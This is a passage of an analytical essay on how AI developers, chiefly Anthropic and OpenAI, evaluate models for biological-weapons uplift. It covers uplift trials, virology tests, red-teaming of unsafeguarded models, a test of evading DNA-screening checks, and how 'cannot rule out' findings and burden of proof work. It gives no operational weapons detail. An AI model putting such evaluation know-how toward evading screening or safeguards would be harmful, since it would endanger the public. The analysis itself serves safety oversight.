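The upper limit of 5× is harder to make sense of. Epoch AI pointed out in June 2025 that five times the internet group's 25% is 125%, and asked whether a group had to score that high to show significant additional risk. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100%, no model could have exceeded 4×, even if everyone using it had written a perfect plan.

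Anthropic also expressed the limit as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. Epoch AI suggested that it might mean the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the Claude group's score. Under that definition, a raw uplift of 0.8 is equivalent to a 5× uplift, so the Claude group would still have needed an impossible score of 125%. If raw uplift is the difference between the average scores, the Claude group would have needed 105%.

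A more workable possibility is that the later figure of 0.8 is left over from a rule for the Sonnet 3.7 trial. Before that trial, Anthropic said that an average of 80% in the group using Claude would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and that scores below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. If the 0.8 comes from this rule, the Opus 4 trial could have ruled the capability in, and Opus 4's 63% would fall between the two levels. That score is also only seven points short of 70%, the average that corresponds to an uplift of 2.8×.

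The origin of the 5× limit may explain the problem. Few novices succeed in a real laboratory without help, so a large ratio is possible. In Active Site's later laboratory trial, for example, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks, so a model could in principle have multiplied that rate by 15. When Anthropic moved the limits to a written exercise in which the internet group scored 25%, the upper limit probably stopped being usable, though the lower one still was.

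The limits also stayed the same when the grading changed. In the original trial of Sonnet 3.7, contractors' average scores rose from 24% to 50% with the model and Anthropic employees' scores rose from 27% to 57%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of about 2.1×. After Deloitte updated its rubric, Sonnet 3.7's uplift fell to 1.53×. If the new rubric lowered Opus 4's result in the same proportion, the old one would have produced an uplift of about 3.5×, well above the acceptable limit. This estimate is speculative because a rubric may not affect two models equally, but it shows that the choice of rubric can matter as much as sampling error.

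Even an average of 80% would have been limited evidence of the capability, because the participants only had to write a plan.

### The other ASL-3 tests

The remaining tests for ASL-3 mostly measured the model alone. Their results, as Anthropic published them in May 2025, were:

| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
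| Long-form virology, task 2 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | better than or equal to experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | experts' average of 22.1% | above | above |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | human level on all four | human level on three | close to human level |
| DNA-screening test | complete success for at least one pathogen | not reached | not reached |
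| Expert red-teaming | no fixed threshold | substantially more risk in some areas | some improvement |

The long-form virology tasks, which SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science helped to develop, gave the most worrying results. A model uses software tools to work through a long process, designing a workflow and writing laboratory protocols, and must complete every subtask correctly to succeed fully. Anthropic intended scores between 50% and 80% to trigger further evaluation.

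Anthropic evidently did not treat passing a rule-in threshold on one test as enough to rule the capability in. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above the rule-in threshold, but Anthropic wrote only that the two scores increased its level of concern, not that the model had the capability. In August, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 86% on the same task for Claude Opus 4.1, an updated version of the model, and again described the ASL-3 safeguards as precautionary.

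One reason to discount the 83% is that it was the best score from five attempts, and a novice might not be able to tell which answer was best. Anthropic made much the same argument about a creative biology test, where it preferred the average score because an attacker could not verify which answers were correct, but it reported the higher figure for the virology tasks.

The August addendum also breaks the scores down. On the first task, Opus 4 scored 98% for sequence design and 85% for laboratory protocols, with the overall score now given as 84%. On the second, it scored 91% and 79%, with an overall score of 72%. Each overall score equals the product of its two components, to within rounding. If Anthropic calculated it this way, a low score on either component would reduce the total, and protocols scored lower on both tasks. Anthropic attributed the improvement over earlier models mainly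 to sequence design, which is done on a computer, so the tasks showed less progress in protocols, the part closest to laboratory work.

On the knowledge questions, by contrast, Opus 4 came no closer to the threshold than models that Anthropic had already released under ASL-2. Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons and compared the model's answers with those of people at three levels of training, the highest being a doctorate in the field. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, ten short of the threshold. Sonnet 4 also beat them on 17, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each done so on 18.

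But people graded these answers by hand, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable. In Sonnet 3.7's system card, it had reported that model's score as 17 rather than 18. A difference of one question is too small to matter, and grading errors would have to be very large to hide a gap of ten. The result is one of the better pieces of evidence that Opus 4 lacked the capability, although it concerns what the model knew about weapons and not how well it could guide someone through the work.

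The Virology Capabilities Test could no longer help rule out the threshold for any of these models, because even Sonnet 3.7 had scored above the experts' average. Anthropic called the test saturated. Epoch AI, which used that word only for tests on which models approach full marks, thought this was probably a mistake because the best score at the time was 43.8%, from OpenAI's o3.

Anthropic had set the virology threshold differently for Sonnet 3.7, requiring consistent expert-level performance in every subfield tested, which is harder to achieve than a good average. In the Sonnet 3.7 card, Anthropic had also called LAB-Bench saturated and no longer valid for ruling out ASL-3. For Opus 4, it again listed a LAB-Bench threshold, human-level performance on all four parts. Opus 4 missed this threshold because it did poorly at interpreting figures, scoring 48% according to the August addendum.

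A commenter on *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noticed that the numerical thresholds were in the system card, not the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy did not define an exact threshold because Anthropic was uncertain how to choose one. This let the company revise its tests as models improved, as it needed to, but it also meant that no fixed rule determined what verdict a given set of scores should lead to.

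The DNA-screening test measured whether a model could get around the checks that DNA suppliers use to prevent misuse. Every model met some of the criteria, but none met all of them in a single design. Anthropic found in August that it had plotted two of the criteria incorrectly in the original card, and published a corrected chart. The error did not change the finding that no model met them all.

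Much of the evidence for caution came from red-teaming. Deloitte staff with extensive biosecurity experience questioned the models, including versions without safeguards, over three days and wrote a report on whether releasing them without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase risk. According to Anthropic, they found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of weapon acquisition. Several outside testers also said that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

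These judgements are hard to check because they come without scores, but experts can notice things that a fixed set of questions misses, such as whether a model stays useful over a long conversation. The red-teamers also found that both Claude 4 models made critical errors that would have prevented success "for many actors". In the Sonnet 3.7 card, Anthropic had written that such errors would have prevented success, without that qualification. The newer wording leaves open the possibility that some people could notice and correct the errors.

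### What Anthropic did rule out

Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 on less decisive evidence than its published thresholds might suggest. Both of the model's virology scores were above the 50% rule-out threshold, which called for further evaluation. Anthropic correctly noted that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in threshold, but ruling the capability out requires scores below the rule-out threshold. Anthropic could not clear the model on the Virology Capabilities Test, and could clear it on the planning trial only under some meanings of "±".

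The case for clearing Sonnet 4 relied heavily on comparisons with other models. Deloitte's experts found that it performed similarly to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4, and Anthropic had already decided that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough from the threshold. Yet Sonnet 3.7 had scored 69.7% on a long-form virology task, and Anthropic had acknowledged at the time that this score could not conclusively rule ASL-3 in or out. Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 3.7 because the model made critical errors and gave limited help overall.

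*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, another post on LessWrong, argues that companies usually fail to explain, especially for biological threats, why results that often seem strong indicate safety. This objection applies better to Sonnet 4 than to Opus 4. A developer that clears a model has to explain why a score of 55% or 63.5% is reassuring, but Anthropic claimed only that it could not rule out the threshold for Opus 4. Its experts' impressions and the 21-point gap in the planning trial support treating the two models differently, but they are weaker evidence that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold.

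Anthropic also ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4. That threshold concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, for example in designing novel weapons, so the tests were more demanding. The AI company Faculty helped to develop six computational biology tasks, each with a lower bound below which a model clearly could not do the work. On four tasks, all the models scored below the lower bound. On a fifth, half of the outputs from the two Claude 4 models scored above it, and on the sixth, a substantial number did.

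Anthropic discounted some of the high scores because models could get them by finding published answers or remembering them from training. This objection is reasonable if the concern is novel weapons, which have no published answers. In the creative biology test, Opus 4 averaged 45%, close to Sonnet 3.7's 41%. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score only about 10%, so Anthropic treated the lack of improvement, rather than the score itself, as weak evidence. An outside expert who spent two days with the model found that it provided some uplift in at least one area, but about as much as Sonnet 3.7 did.

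Anthropic reached both of these conclusions, like the one about Opus 4 and ASL-3, by weighing mixed results rather than applying a fixed rule to the scores. For Opus 4, the planning trial, the virology tasks and the red-teaming together outweighed the poor result on the knowledge questions.

### Epoch AI's assessment

Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg agreed with the decision but criticised much of the evidence. They examined biological risk evaluations at eight AI companies and found Anthropic's the most comprehensive. Of the eight, only Anthropic had given clear risk thresholds for individual tests, and they could question its 5× limit because it had published the number.

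Ho and Berg objected most strongly to what Anthropic left out. It had not published the rubric for the planning trial, so outsiders could not judge what a score of 63% meant. Ho and Berg accepted that publishing some details might help an attacker, but thought this could not explain every omission. The range of possible scores, for instance, would reveal nothing dangerous. They also found Anthropic's process for getting from the results to ASL-3 rather opaque. Anthropic had said that it withheld some thresholds and results because they were sensitive. It had also said that its best estimates of real-world uplift relied on a probabilistic model, but it did not include the model's output.

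Readers therefore have to take the company's word for much of this. Developers have an incentive to understate dangerous capabilities, as Ho and Berg also noted. That incentive is less of a concern for the Opus 4 decision, in which Anthropic accepted the stronger safeguards, than for a decision to clear a model, such as Sonnet 4. Outsiders also could not compare companies. Epoch AI considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody had published results from a trial like Anthropic's of people using o4-mini.

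Sceptics say such tests miss obstacles including physical skill, which people learn by doing experiments and can't easily put into words, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to get unnoticed. Epoch AI found that developers' tests barely covered either, but it was not convinced that these obstacles settled the matter. Virologists did not appear to consider physical skill much more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

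Anthropic had a little evidence of its own on physical skill from a 2024 laboratory pilot, in which eight people followed basic protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which it took as a hint that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to support much of a conclusion. In the larger Active Site trial, which Anthropic helped to sponsor, only 9 of 153 novices later completed a harder set of tasks, so the pilot had probably made laboratory work look too easy.

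Despite the tests' faults, Ho and Berg judged that Opus 4's results were not poor enough to be reassuring and made the danger plausible. Epoch AI therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, and agreed that the company could not rule out capabilities at that level.

The interval calculation supports the same conclusion without relying on Anthropic's judgement of the other tests. It also shows a weakness of this reasoning, because a developer can fail to rule out a capability simply by running a small trial. With nine people per group, a trial of a model that truly doubled participants' scores would usually be unable to rule out an uplift above the 2.8× limit, even though Anthropic's own standard accepted a doubling. A larger trial could have distinguished such a model from one that exceeded the limit. When Anthropic released Opus 4.1 three months later, it ran only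 automated tests because it considered the update too small to require a new assessment, and it reported no further human trial that might have settled the question.

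## Is "cannot rule out" a statement of probability?

Anthropic attached no probability to its finding that it could not rule out the ASL-3 threshold for Claude Opus 4. The finding still implies something about probability, because an assessor who thought the chance was practically zero would have ruled the capability out. Taken literally, a "cannot rule out" finding means:

P(capability | evidence) > ε

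The left side is the probability, given the assessor's evidence, that the model has reached the threshold. The symbol ε (epsilon) is the small probability below which the assessor would call the capability ruled out. None of the findings described so far included a value for ε.

Suppose that ε is 1% and that three assessors put the probability of the capability at 2%, 20% and 70%. All three can truthfully say that they cannot rule it out, so a reader who sees only that finding learns very little about which assessor made it. If the reader starts by treating every probability from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the average is 50%. The finding removes the values below 1%, which raises the average to 50.5%. Ruling the capability out would have lowered it to 0.5%.

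Small changes of wording also change ε. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Anthropic explained its decision to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 by saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". In September 2025 it wrote "confidently" instead of "clearly". Either adverb raises the standard of evidence for ruling out a capability, which makes ε smaller and the finding weaker.

### Why "might" has no number

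Philosophers call the kind of possibility involved here epistemic possibility. Something is epistemically possible if a given body of information doesn't rule it out, as when someone looks at a cloudy sky and says that it might rain. In linguistics, von Fintel and Gillies (2008), in *CIA Leaks*, set out the standard analysis of such statements. It starts with B, the set of all situations compatible with the relevant information:

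- "It might be so" is true if it is so in at least one situation in B.
- "It must be so" is true if it is so in every situation in B.

Ruling out a capability means saying that it must be absent. On this analysis, an assessor cannot rule it out if it is present in even one of the situations they still consider possible, however unlikely that situation is. If an assessor is considering 100 equally likely situations, "the model might have the capability" is true whether the capability is present in one of them or in 99.

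This leaves open how much evidence it takes to remove a situation from B. Under the strictest standard, the evidence must logically guarantee that the situation is not the real one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* points out, this standard would rule out hardly anything, and people could truthfully say that, given their evidence, they might be standing on the moon. No trial could clear a model by this standard, because even a very large sample can mislead by chance. Anthropic did clear Claude Sonnet 4, so it must have used a looser standard.

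One looser standard is the probability cut-off above, which the encyclopedia also leaves as an unspecified number between 0 and 1. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes another, under which people can rule something out only if they have enough justification to disbelieve it and consider the question settled, and how much is enough depends on the context. If Huemer is right, ε can change even when the assessor and the evidence stay the same. For example, the same test results might be enough for a researcher to dismiss a possibility in a seminar but not for a company to dismiss it before a release.

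### Whose evidence counts

Epistemic possibility also depends on whose knowledge counts. The philosopher Keith DeRose imagines a man, John, whose doctor runs a test that can rule cancer out but can't confirm it, much like a biology test that has only a rule-out threshold. The test has ruled cancer out, but only the doctor has seen the result. John's wife can properly answer "it's possible" if someone asks whether he has cancer, and she can also properly answer that only the doctors know if someone asks whether it's possible. According to DeRose, her first answer concerns what the family knows and her second concerns what a group including the doctor knows. A later chapter, *'Might' Made Right* (2011), also explains how people use "might" by appealing to the fact that context can leave it unsettled whose knowledge counts.

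Anthropic withheld some of its thresholds and results for Opus 4, so readers of the system card have less evidence than the company. "Anthropic could not rule it out" and "nobody outside Anthropic can rule it out" therefore rest on different evidence, and either could be true without the other. An outsider who repeats Anthropic's finding adds no support for it unless that person has examined the evidence independently.

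A finding can be mistaken even if nobody knows of contrary information at the time. In an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. A more careful reading would have shown that the wreck was at least thirty miles further south. Hacking judges the mate's statement false because the information was in the log.

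On the other hand, people often stand by a "might" statement after learning that the possibility it raised was false. In one of von Fintel and Gillies' examples, Alex says that some keys might be in a drawer. When they aren't there, Alex insists the statement was right because the keys might have been there.

The difference matters for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and later found that it had not. If the company reached the second finding by rereading its existing results, its first statement resembles the mate's. If it ran new tests, the first statement was true at the time and later became outdated. Google DeepMind called for more evaluation in the original model card, which suggests that it ran new tests.

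Von Fintel and Gillies add that listeners can object to the grounds for a "might" claim even if the claim is true. Readers can fairly criticise a developer in this way when its "cannot rule out" finding is true but its trial was too small to exclude anything.

### What the finding suggests beyond its literal meaning

People don't usually mention every possibility their evidence leaves open. The philosophers Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew accept a very strict standard, on which almost anything is possible, and conclude that mentioning a possibility would normally be strange. A speaker who mentions one therefore suggests that there is a compelling reason to take it seriously. Von Fintel and Gillies similarly call a claim that something is possible "more than just a profession of ignorance". In their view, the speaker is picking out a possibility that listeners should not ignore, often because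 there is positive evidence for it.

The best reason to think that a "cannot rule out" finding carries information about probability is implicature, which is what listeners infer from a speaker's choice to say something, beyond what the words literally mean. Companies don't announce that they cannot rule out a spelling checker helping someone make a weapon. When a developer makes such an announcement about an AI model, readers can reasonably infer that the developer knows something about the model that makes the possibility worth attention. They can't infer how large the probability is, because a biological weapon is dangerous enough that even a 2% chance of helping someone make one is worth mentioning.

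The inference is also weaker when speakers have to address a subject. A surgeon who stops to warn a patient about a rare complication has probably seen something worrying, while a consent form lists the same complication for everyone. Developers' safety policies require them to assess biological risk in their most capable models, so system cards routinely discuss it. The verdict is more informative than the mention, because the developer could have given a different verdict.

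A change of verdict between models is more informative than a single finding. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not require ASL-3, but could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 did. If ε, the probability below which a risk counts as ruled out, stayed the same, then the probability that the model required ASL-3 rose from below ε to above it. With ε at 5%, that could be a rise from 4% to 6% or from 1% to 60%.

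The probability can also rise because assessors have lost a source of reassurance. In the earlier illustrative Bayes' rule example, a model that failed a useful test had a 0.5% chance of having the capability, and a model that passed a nearly saturated test had a 5.3% chance. An assessor with an ε of 1% would rule out the capability for the first model but not for the second. Yet passing the test raised the second model's probability only slightly, from 5% to 5.3%. Readers who see only the two verdicts might think testers had discovered something alarming.

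The planning trial and red-teaming results for Opus 4 suggest that the evidence shifted towards the model having the capability. The change of verdict alone would not show this, because a stricter standard or a smaller trial could also have caused that change.

Some readers may also infer an upper limit. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely would usually say it will "probably" rain, so someone who says only that it "might" rain seems to think the chance is lower. This inference is unreliable when a developer says it cannot rule something out. Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. An assessor who saw a 2% chance that the model had reached the threshold and one who saw a 70% chance might both say they had not determined this. A developer also has a commercial reason to prefer the milder phrase.

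The phrase also doesn't show how confident an assessor is in a probability. One assessor might put a model's chance of having a capability at 20% after several large trials, and another might give the same figure as little more than a guess. Both would report that they cannot rule it out, but one good trial could completely change the second assessor's estimate. US intelligence agencies address this problem by including a box in their national intelligence estimates that explains the difference between the likelihood of a judgement and the agencies' confidence in it. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, traces this practice to the reforms that followed the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes.

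### From capability to harm

Even an exact probability that a model has reached the threshold would not be the probability of an attack. A "cannot rule out" finding concerns the capability, but readers may also want to know how likely someone is to use it successfully and how much harm to expect. An invented example shows how far apart these quantities can be. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

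- The model has the capability: 20%.
- In a given year, a group that wants to carry out a biological attack tries to use the model: 10%.
- The group gets the help it needs despite the safeguards: 25%.
- The group succeeds in an attack that would have failed without the model: 2%.

The probability of a successful attack because of the model is then:

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.0001

This is 0.01% a year, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that one successful attack in ten starts a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and that the other nine kill 100 people each. The expected number of deaths is:

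0.0001 × (0.1 × 10,000,000 + 0.9 × 100) ≈ 100 a year

In nearly every year, nobody would die in such an attack. Almost all of the 100 expected deaths a year come from a pandemic with a yearly probability of one in 100,000. The table applies the same assumptions to the three assessors.

| Probability that the model has the capability | Probability of a successful attack because of the model, per year | Expected deaths per year |
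|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.001% | 10 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 70% | 0.035% | 350 |

Reading "20%" as a one-in-five chance of an attack overstates the probability by a factor of 2,000, but even a 0.01% chance is a concern because an attack could kill many people. Anthropic places AI and biological risk among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledges that its staff debate the size of the risk and whether they can meaningfully estimate it.

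Uncertainty about the later steps can matter more than uncertainty about the capability. If each of the last three probabilities could be three times higher or lower, the chance of an attack could be 27 times higher or lower, a range of about 700-fold. The most and least worried of the three assessors differ by a factor of only 35. Two people could therefore agree about a model's test results but disagree widely about the danger, because they have different views on how many people want to carry out such an attack or how often attempts would fail for other reasons.

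Safeguards also affect the later steps. If better classifiers reduced the group's chance of getting help from 25% to 2.5%, the probability of an attack would also fall by 90%. The probability that the model has the capability would still be 20%, because the threshold applies to the model without safeguards. The same "cannot rule out" finding could therefore accompany either a dangerous release or a fairly safe one.

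The example treats the capability as all or nothing, although a model just below a threshold can still give some help. It also leaves out attacks that would have succeeded without the model but that the model made deadlier. A more realistic calculation would include both effects, but it would still need separate figures for capability, attack and harm.

Anthropic's more recent assessments separate these quantities more clearly. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview evaluations, describes the model as probably having crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, while Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. According to the summary, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy gives less weight to ruling thresholds in or out and more to overall risk. Anthropic also judged risk separately for Claude Opus 5, concluding that the model's chemical and biological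 risk did not exceed that of Claude Mythos 5.

Readers can easily mistake a precise finding on a narrow question for an answer to a broad one. The 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran opened with the high-confidence judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A footnote defined "programme" as weapon design and covert uranium work, excluding Iran's declared civil enrichment. But as Treverton explains, policymakers wanted to know how worried to be about Iran's nuclear activities as a whole, and producing enough nuclear material would take Iran longer than designing a weapon. The judgement held up in later years, but it caused a furore because it seemed to answer the policymakers' question.

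### Uncertain facts and vague thresholds

So far, the probability has concerned a fact that assessors don't know, but part of the difficulty may be where to set the threshold for significant help. Suppose a trial shows beyond doubt that a model doubles the share of novices who can complete a difficult laboratory task, from 5% to 10%. One expert considers this significant help because twice as many people can now do something dangerous, while another doesn't because 90% still fail. They agree on all the facts, so a larger trial wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

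"Significantly" is a vague word, like "tall" or "bald". It clearly applies in some cases and clearly doesn't in others, but competent speakers disagree about the cases in between. Some philosophers think nothing makes either answer correct in those cases. Others, including Timothy Williamson, think a sharp boundary exists but nobody can discover where it is. On both views, an experiment on the model would not find a boundary.

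The model crosses the threshold if u ≥ t, where u is the uplift it gives and t is the smallest uplift that counts as significant. Larger trials reduce the uncertainty about u but don't help determine t. Suppose that reasonable people's choices of t are spread evenly between 1.5× and 3×, and that a perfect trial finds u to be exactly 2×. A third of those people would then say that the model has crossed the threshold. It would be misleading to report this as a one-in-three chance that the model is dangerous, because the fraction measures disagreement about what "significant" means.

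The planning trial of Opus 4 shows how much the finding depends on the limit t. If Anthropic's "±" was a standard deviation, the interval for the uplift was about 1.75× to 3.6×, which includes the 2.8× limit. The same data would have ruled out an excess over a limit of 4× and shown an excess over a limit of 1.5×.

"Significantly" is also not the only vague term. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold concerned people with a "basic" technical background, and under its policy assessors had to judge whether a model was "sufficiently" far below the threshold. If a model clearly helped graduate students and clearly didn't help people who left school at 16, assessors might still disagree about which group the threshold covered.

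Testing is still useful when the threshold is vague. If a large trial found that a model made no difference, or that it increased novices' success tenfold, nearly everyone would agree on which side of the threshold the model fell. But for a model between these extremes, a developer could learn everything that tests can show and still report that it cannot rule the capability out. To end the uncertainty, the developer would have to decide what "significantly" means.

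## Is it a choice about who must prove what?

A developer that can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold still has to choose safeguards for it. It will add safeguards if its rule is to do so until it can show that the model is below the threshold, but not if its rule is to wait until someone shows that the model is above it. The same evidence can therefore lead to different safeguards, depending on where the rule places the burden of proof.

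### Burden and standard

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence settles nothing. The standard of proof is how much evidence is enough to win. A prosecutor and a person suing for damages both carry the burden, but the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the person suing usually only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. US rules on drugs and dietary supplements place the burden on different parties. A company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but for most supplements the Food and Drug Administration has to show that a product is unsafe before forcing it off the market.

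The table applies four possible rules to the three assessors from the earlier example, who put the probability that a model has the capability at 2%, 20% and 70%.

| Rule | Assessor at 2% | Assessor at 20% | Assessor at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards unless the probability is below 1% | add | add | add |
| Add safeguards unless the probability is below 10% | don't add | add | add |
| Add safeguards only if the probability is above 50% | don't add | don't add | add |
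| Add safeguards only if the probability is above 95% | don't add | don't add | don't add |

The top two rules put the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe, and the bottom two put it on whoever claims it is dangerous. For the assessor at 20%, only the burden matters, because the answer is the same under both standards. The standard matters more for the other two assessors, who are fairly close to proving a case.

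Although each rule amounts to a single cut-off, the burden of proof matters as well as the standard when a developer has hardly any evidence. A developer that runs no tests cannot show that its model is safe, so under the top two rules it has to add safeguards. Under the bottom two it can release the model without them, so a developer that wants to avoid the expense of safeguards does best not to test for danger at all.

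### Anthropic's rule in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, put the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below every relevant threshold, it committed to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This rule could apply even to a model that Anthropic thought was probably below the threshold.

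Anthropic had anticipated this. It wrote in a footnote to its policy that there might be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk "to our satisfaction". The finding on Opus 4 meant that Anthropic had not proved its case for ASL-2, so the rule required it to add safeguards. If the rule had instead required proof that the model had reached the threshold, the same finding would not have required any new safeguards.

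Anthropic introduced the requirement for an "affirmative case" in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It had previously relied on tests specified in advance, but came to think these might miss new risks or be stricter than the real concern justified.

To make its case in 2025, Anthropic had to do four things:

- Identify the most likely and most serious ways in which people might misuse the model, and argue convincingly that it had left no substantial one untested.
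- Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that low scores were not due to faults in the tests.
- Show that researchers with resources like those of a realistic attacker could not get sufficiently useful results from a version without safety training.
- Forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation would improve the results before the next full round of testing.

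Anthropic could fail at any one of these without seeing a worrying score. For example, it might discover a kind of attack that none of its tests covered.

The standard of proof was much less clear than the burden. Anthropic's leaders had to decide whether the company had "sufficiently established" that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. The same policy also required "strong evidence" that the model lacked the skills. Many people would call a 20% chance unlikely, but few would call test results "strong evidence" if they left a 20% chance that the model could help an amateur make a weapon. Two careful readers could therefore apply the policy to the same model and disagree about whether it needed ASL-3.

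The burden also applied only to some models. Anthropic required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. It defined this as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic improvements), or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment. Otherwise the previous verdict stood, so for a minor update the burden was in effect on anyone who thought the verdict should change.

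### OpenAI's change of wording

OpenAI defines High capability by what a model could do for a novice, whether or not anyone has shown that it can. In 2025 OpenAI still applied the level to ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that they met it. Like Anthropic, it treated doubt as a reason to add safeguards, but it presented this as a precaution for each launch.

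By June 2026 the wording was firmer. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training for biology and drug research. OpenAI wrote that its evaluations in biology and chemistry "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below the threshold for Critical, the next level. Later in the card, it wrote that it was "treating this launch as High capability", as it had for GPT-5.5. OpenAI presented the same tests as the basis for both the reported result and the decision about how to treat the launch.

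Four of the six tests measure knowledge and troubleshooting, and none is a trial comparing people with and without the model. One of the four uses 52 laboratory protocols that scientists wrote from their own experience, with three questions about errors in each. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology troubleshooting, a subject OpenAI had not specifically trained it in.

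The other two tests concern proteins and DNA, and OpenAI named a score on each that would worry it. For the DNA test, the model would have to produce better designs than a freely available program at least 80% of the time, and it fell well short. Neither test provides much evidence about novices, the people OpenAI's definition of High concerns.

The new wording therefore went further than the published evidence about novices. OpenAI may have meant only that the model's scores passed the level at which the company applies its safeguards for High capability. In that case, OpenAI could still lack definitive evidence that the model would help a novice, and its 2025 and 2026 statements would be compatible. If OpenAI meant that the model has the capability, it did not explain what had resolved its earlier doubt.

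The wording probably made little practical difference to this release. OpenAI built the model to answer advanced biology questions that its other models refuse, and offered it only to organisations it had vetted. OpenAI would have had good reason to restrict access to such a model whatever it concluded about novices.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it explained that one of its original hopes had mostly not worked out (Anthropic, 2026). It had expected models to cross recognisable thresholds, at which point it would apply safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. Instead, some models had clearly approached the thresholds, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed them.

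Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example. Its models pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not enough to argue strongly that the risk is high. Anthropic looked for better evidence, for instance by supporting Active Site's laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

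We can picture the zone as the space between two cut-offs. Suppose that Anthropic would need a probability below 5% to call the risk low, and that a government would want a probability above 50% before it regulated. At 20%, Anthropic would have a reason to add safeguards but the government would have no reason to regulate, even if they agreed completely about the evidence. Anthropic put the burden of proof on whoever claims a model is safe, while governments often put it on whoever wants a new law.

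This is why a finding can be enough for the company that makes it but persuade few others. Anthropic wrote that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. To strengthen that case, it would need something a "cannot rule out" finding doesn't provide, either better evidence of danger or a reason for others to accept the burden of proof that it had accepted itself.

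The finding may have more influence on companies that already accept a similar burden of proof. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks, and it notes that some companies have introduced classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons. It also blames slow government action on a political climate that favours competitiveness and economic growth, so clearer evidence might not have persuaded governments to act.

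Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains the commitment to treat a model as having passed a threshold when it is uncertain whether it has. For models that can significantly help people make known weapons (CB-1), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that any developer with such a model make "a strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

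The developer still has the burden of proof, but it now concerns the risk that remains after safeguards. A developer with excellent classifiers might meet it even if its model could clearly help someone make a weapon. The requirement is also weaker in that it is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for known weapons but does not guarantee this.

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, but has no general rule for models where the company can't tell. So far, Anthropic has continued to treat such models as having CB-1 capabilities. Its policy required this in 2025, but now the company decides for each model. Outsiders therefore have less to hold it to if it chooses differently.

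The first system card under the new policy, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, described the change in similar terms. Anthropic said its old policy had required it to determine which safety level each model needed, so it had emphasised whether each test could rule a capability in or out. Now that overall risk mattered more, it might give less detail on whether a model had crossed a threshold if the safeguards to keep risk low were already in place, because that question was "less load-bearing".

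This makes sense for CB-1. Anthropic keeps its classifiers on whether a new model is slightly above or slightly below the threshold, so a long investigation would change little. Whether a model crosses a threshold matters more when crossing it would require something the company is not already doing, which could happen at CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. For a model that crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its protections to a wider range of uses. It also recommends that developers secure their models against theft by well-resourced attackers.

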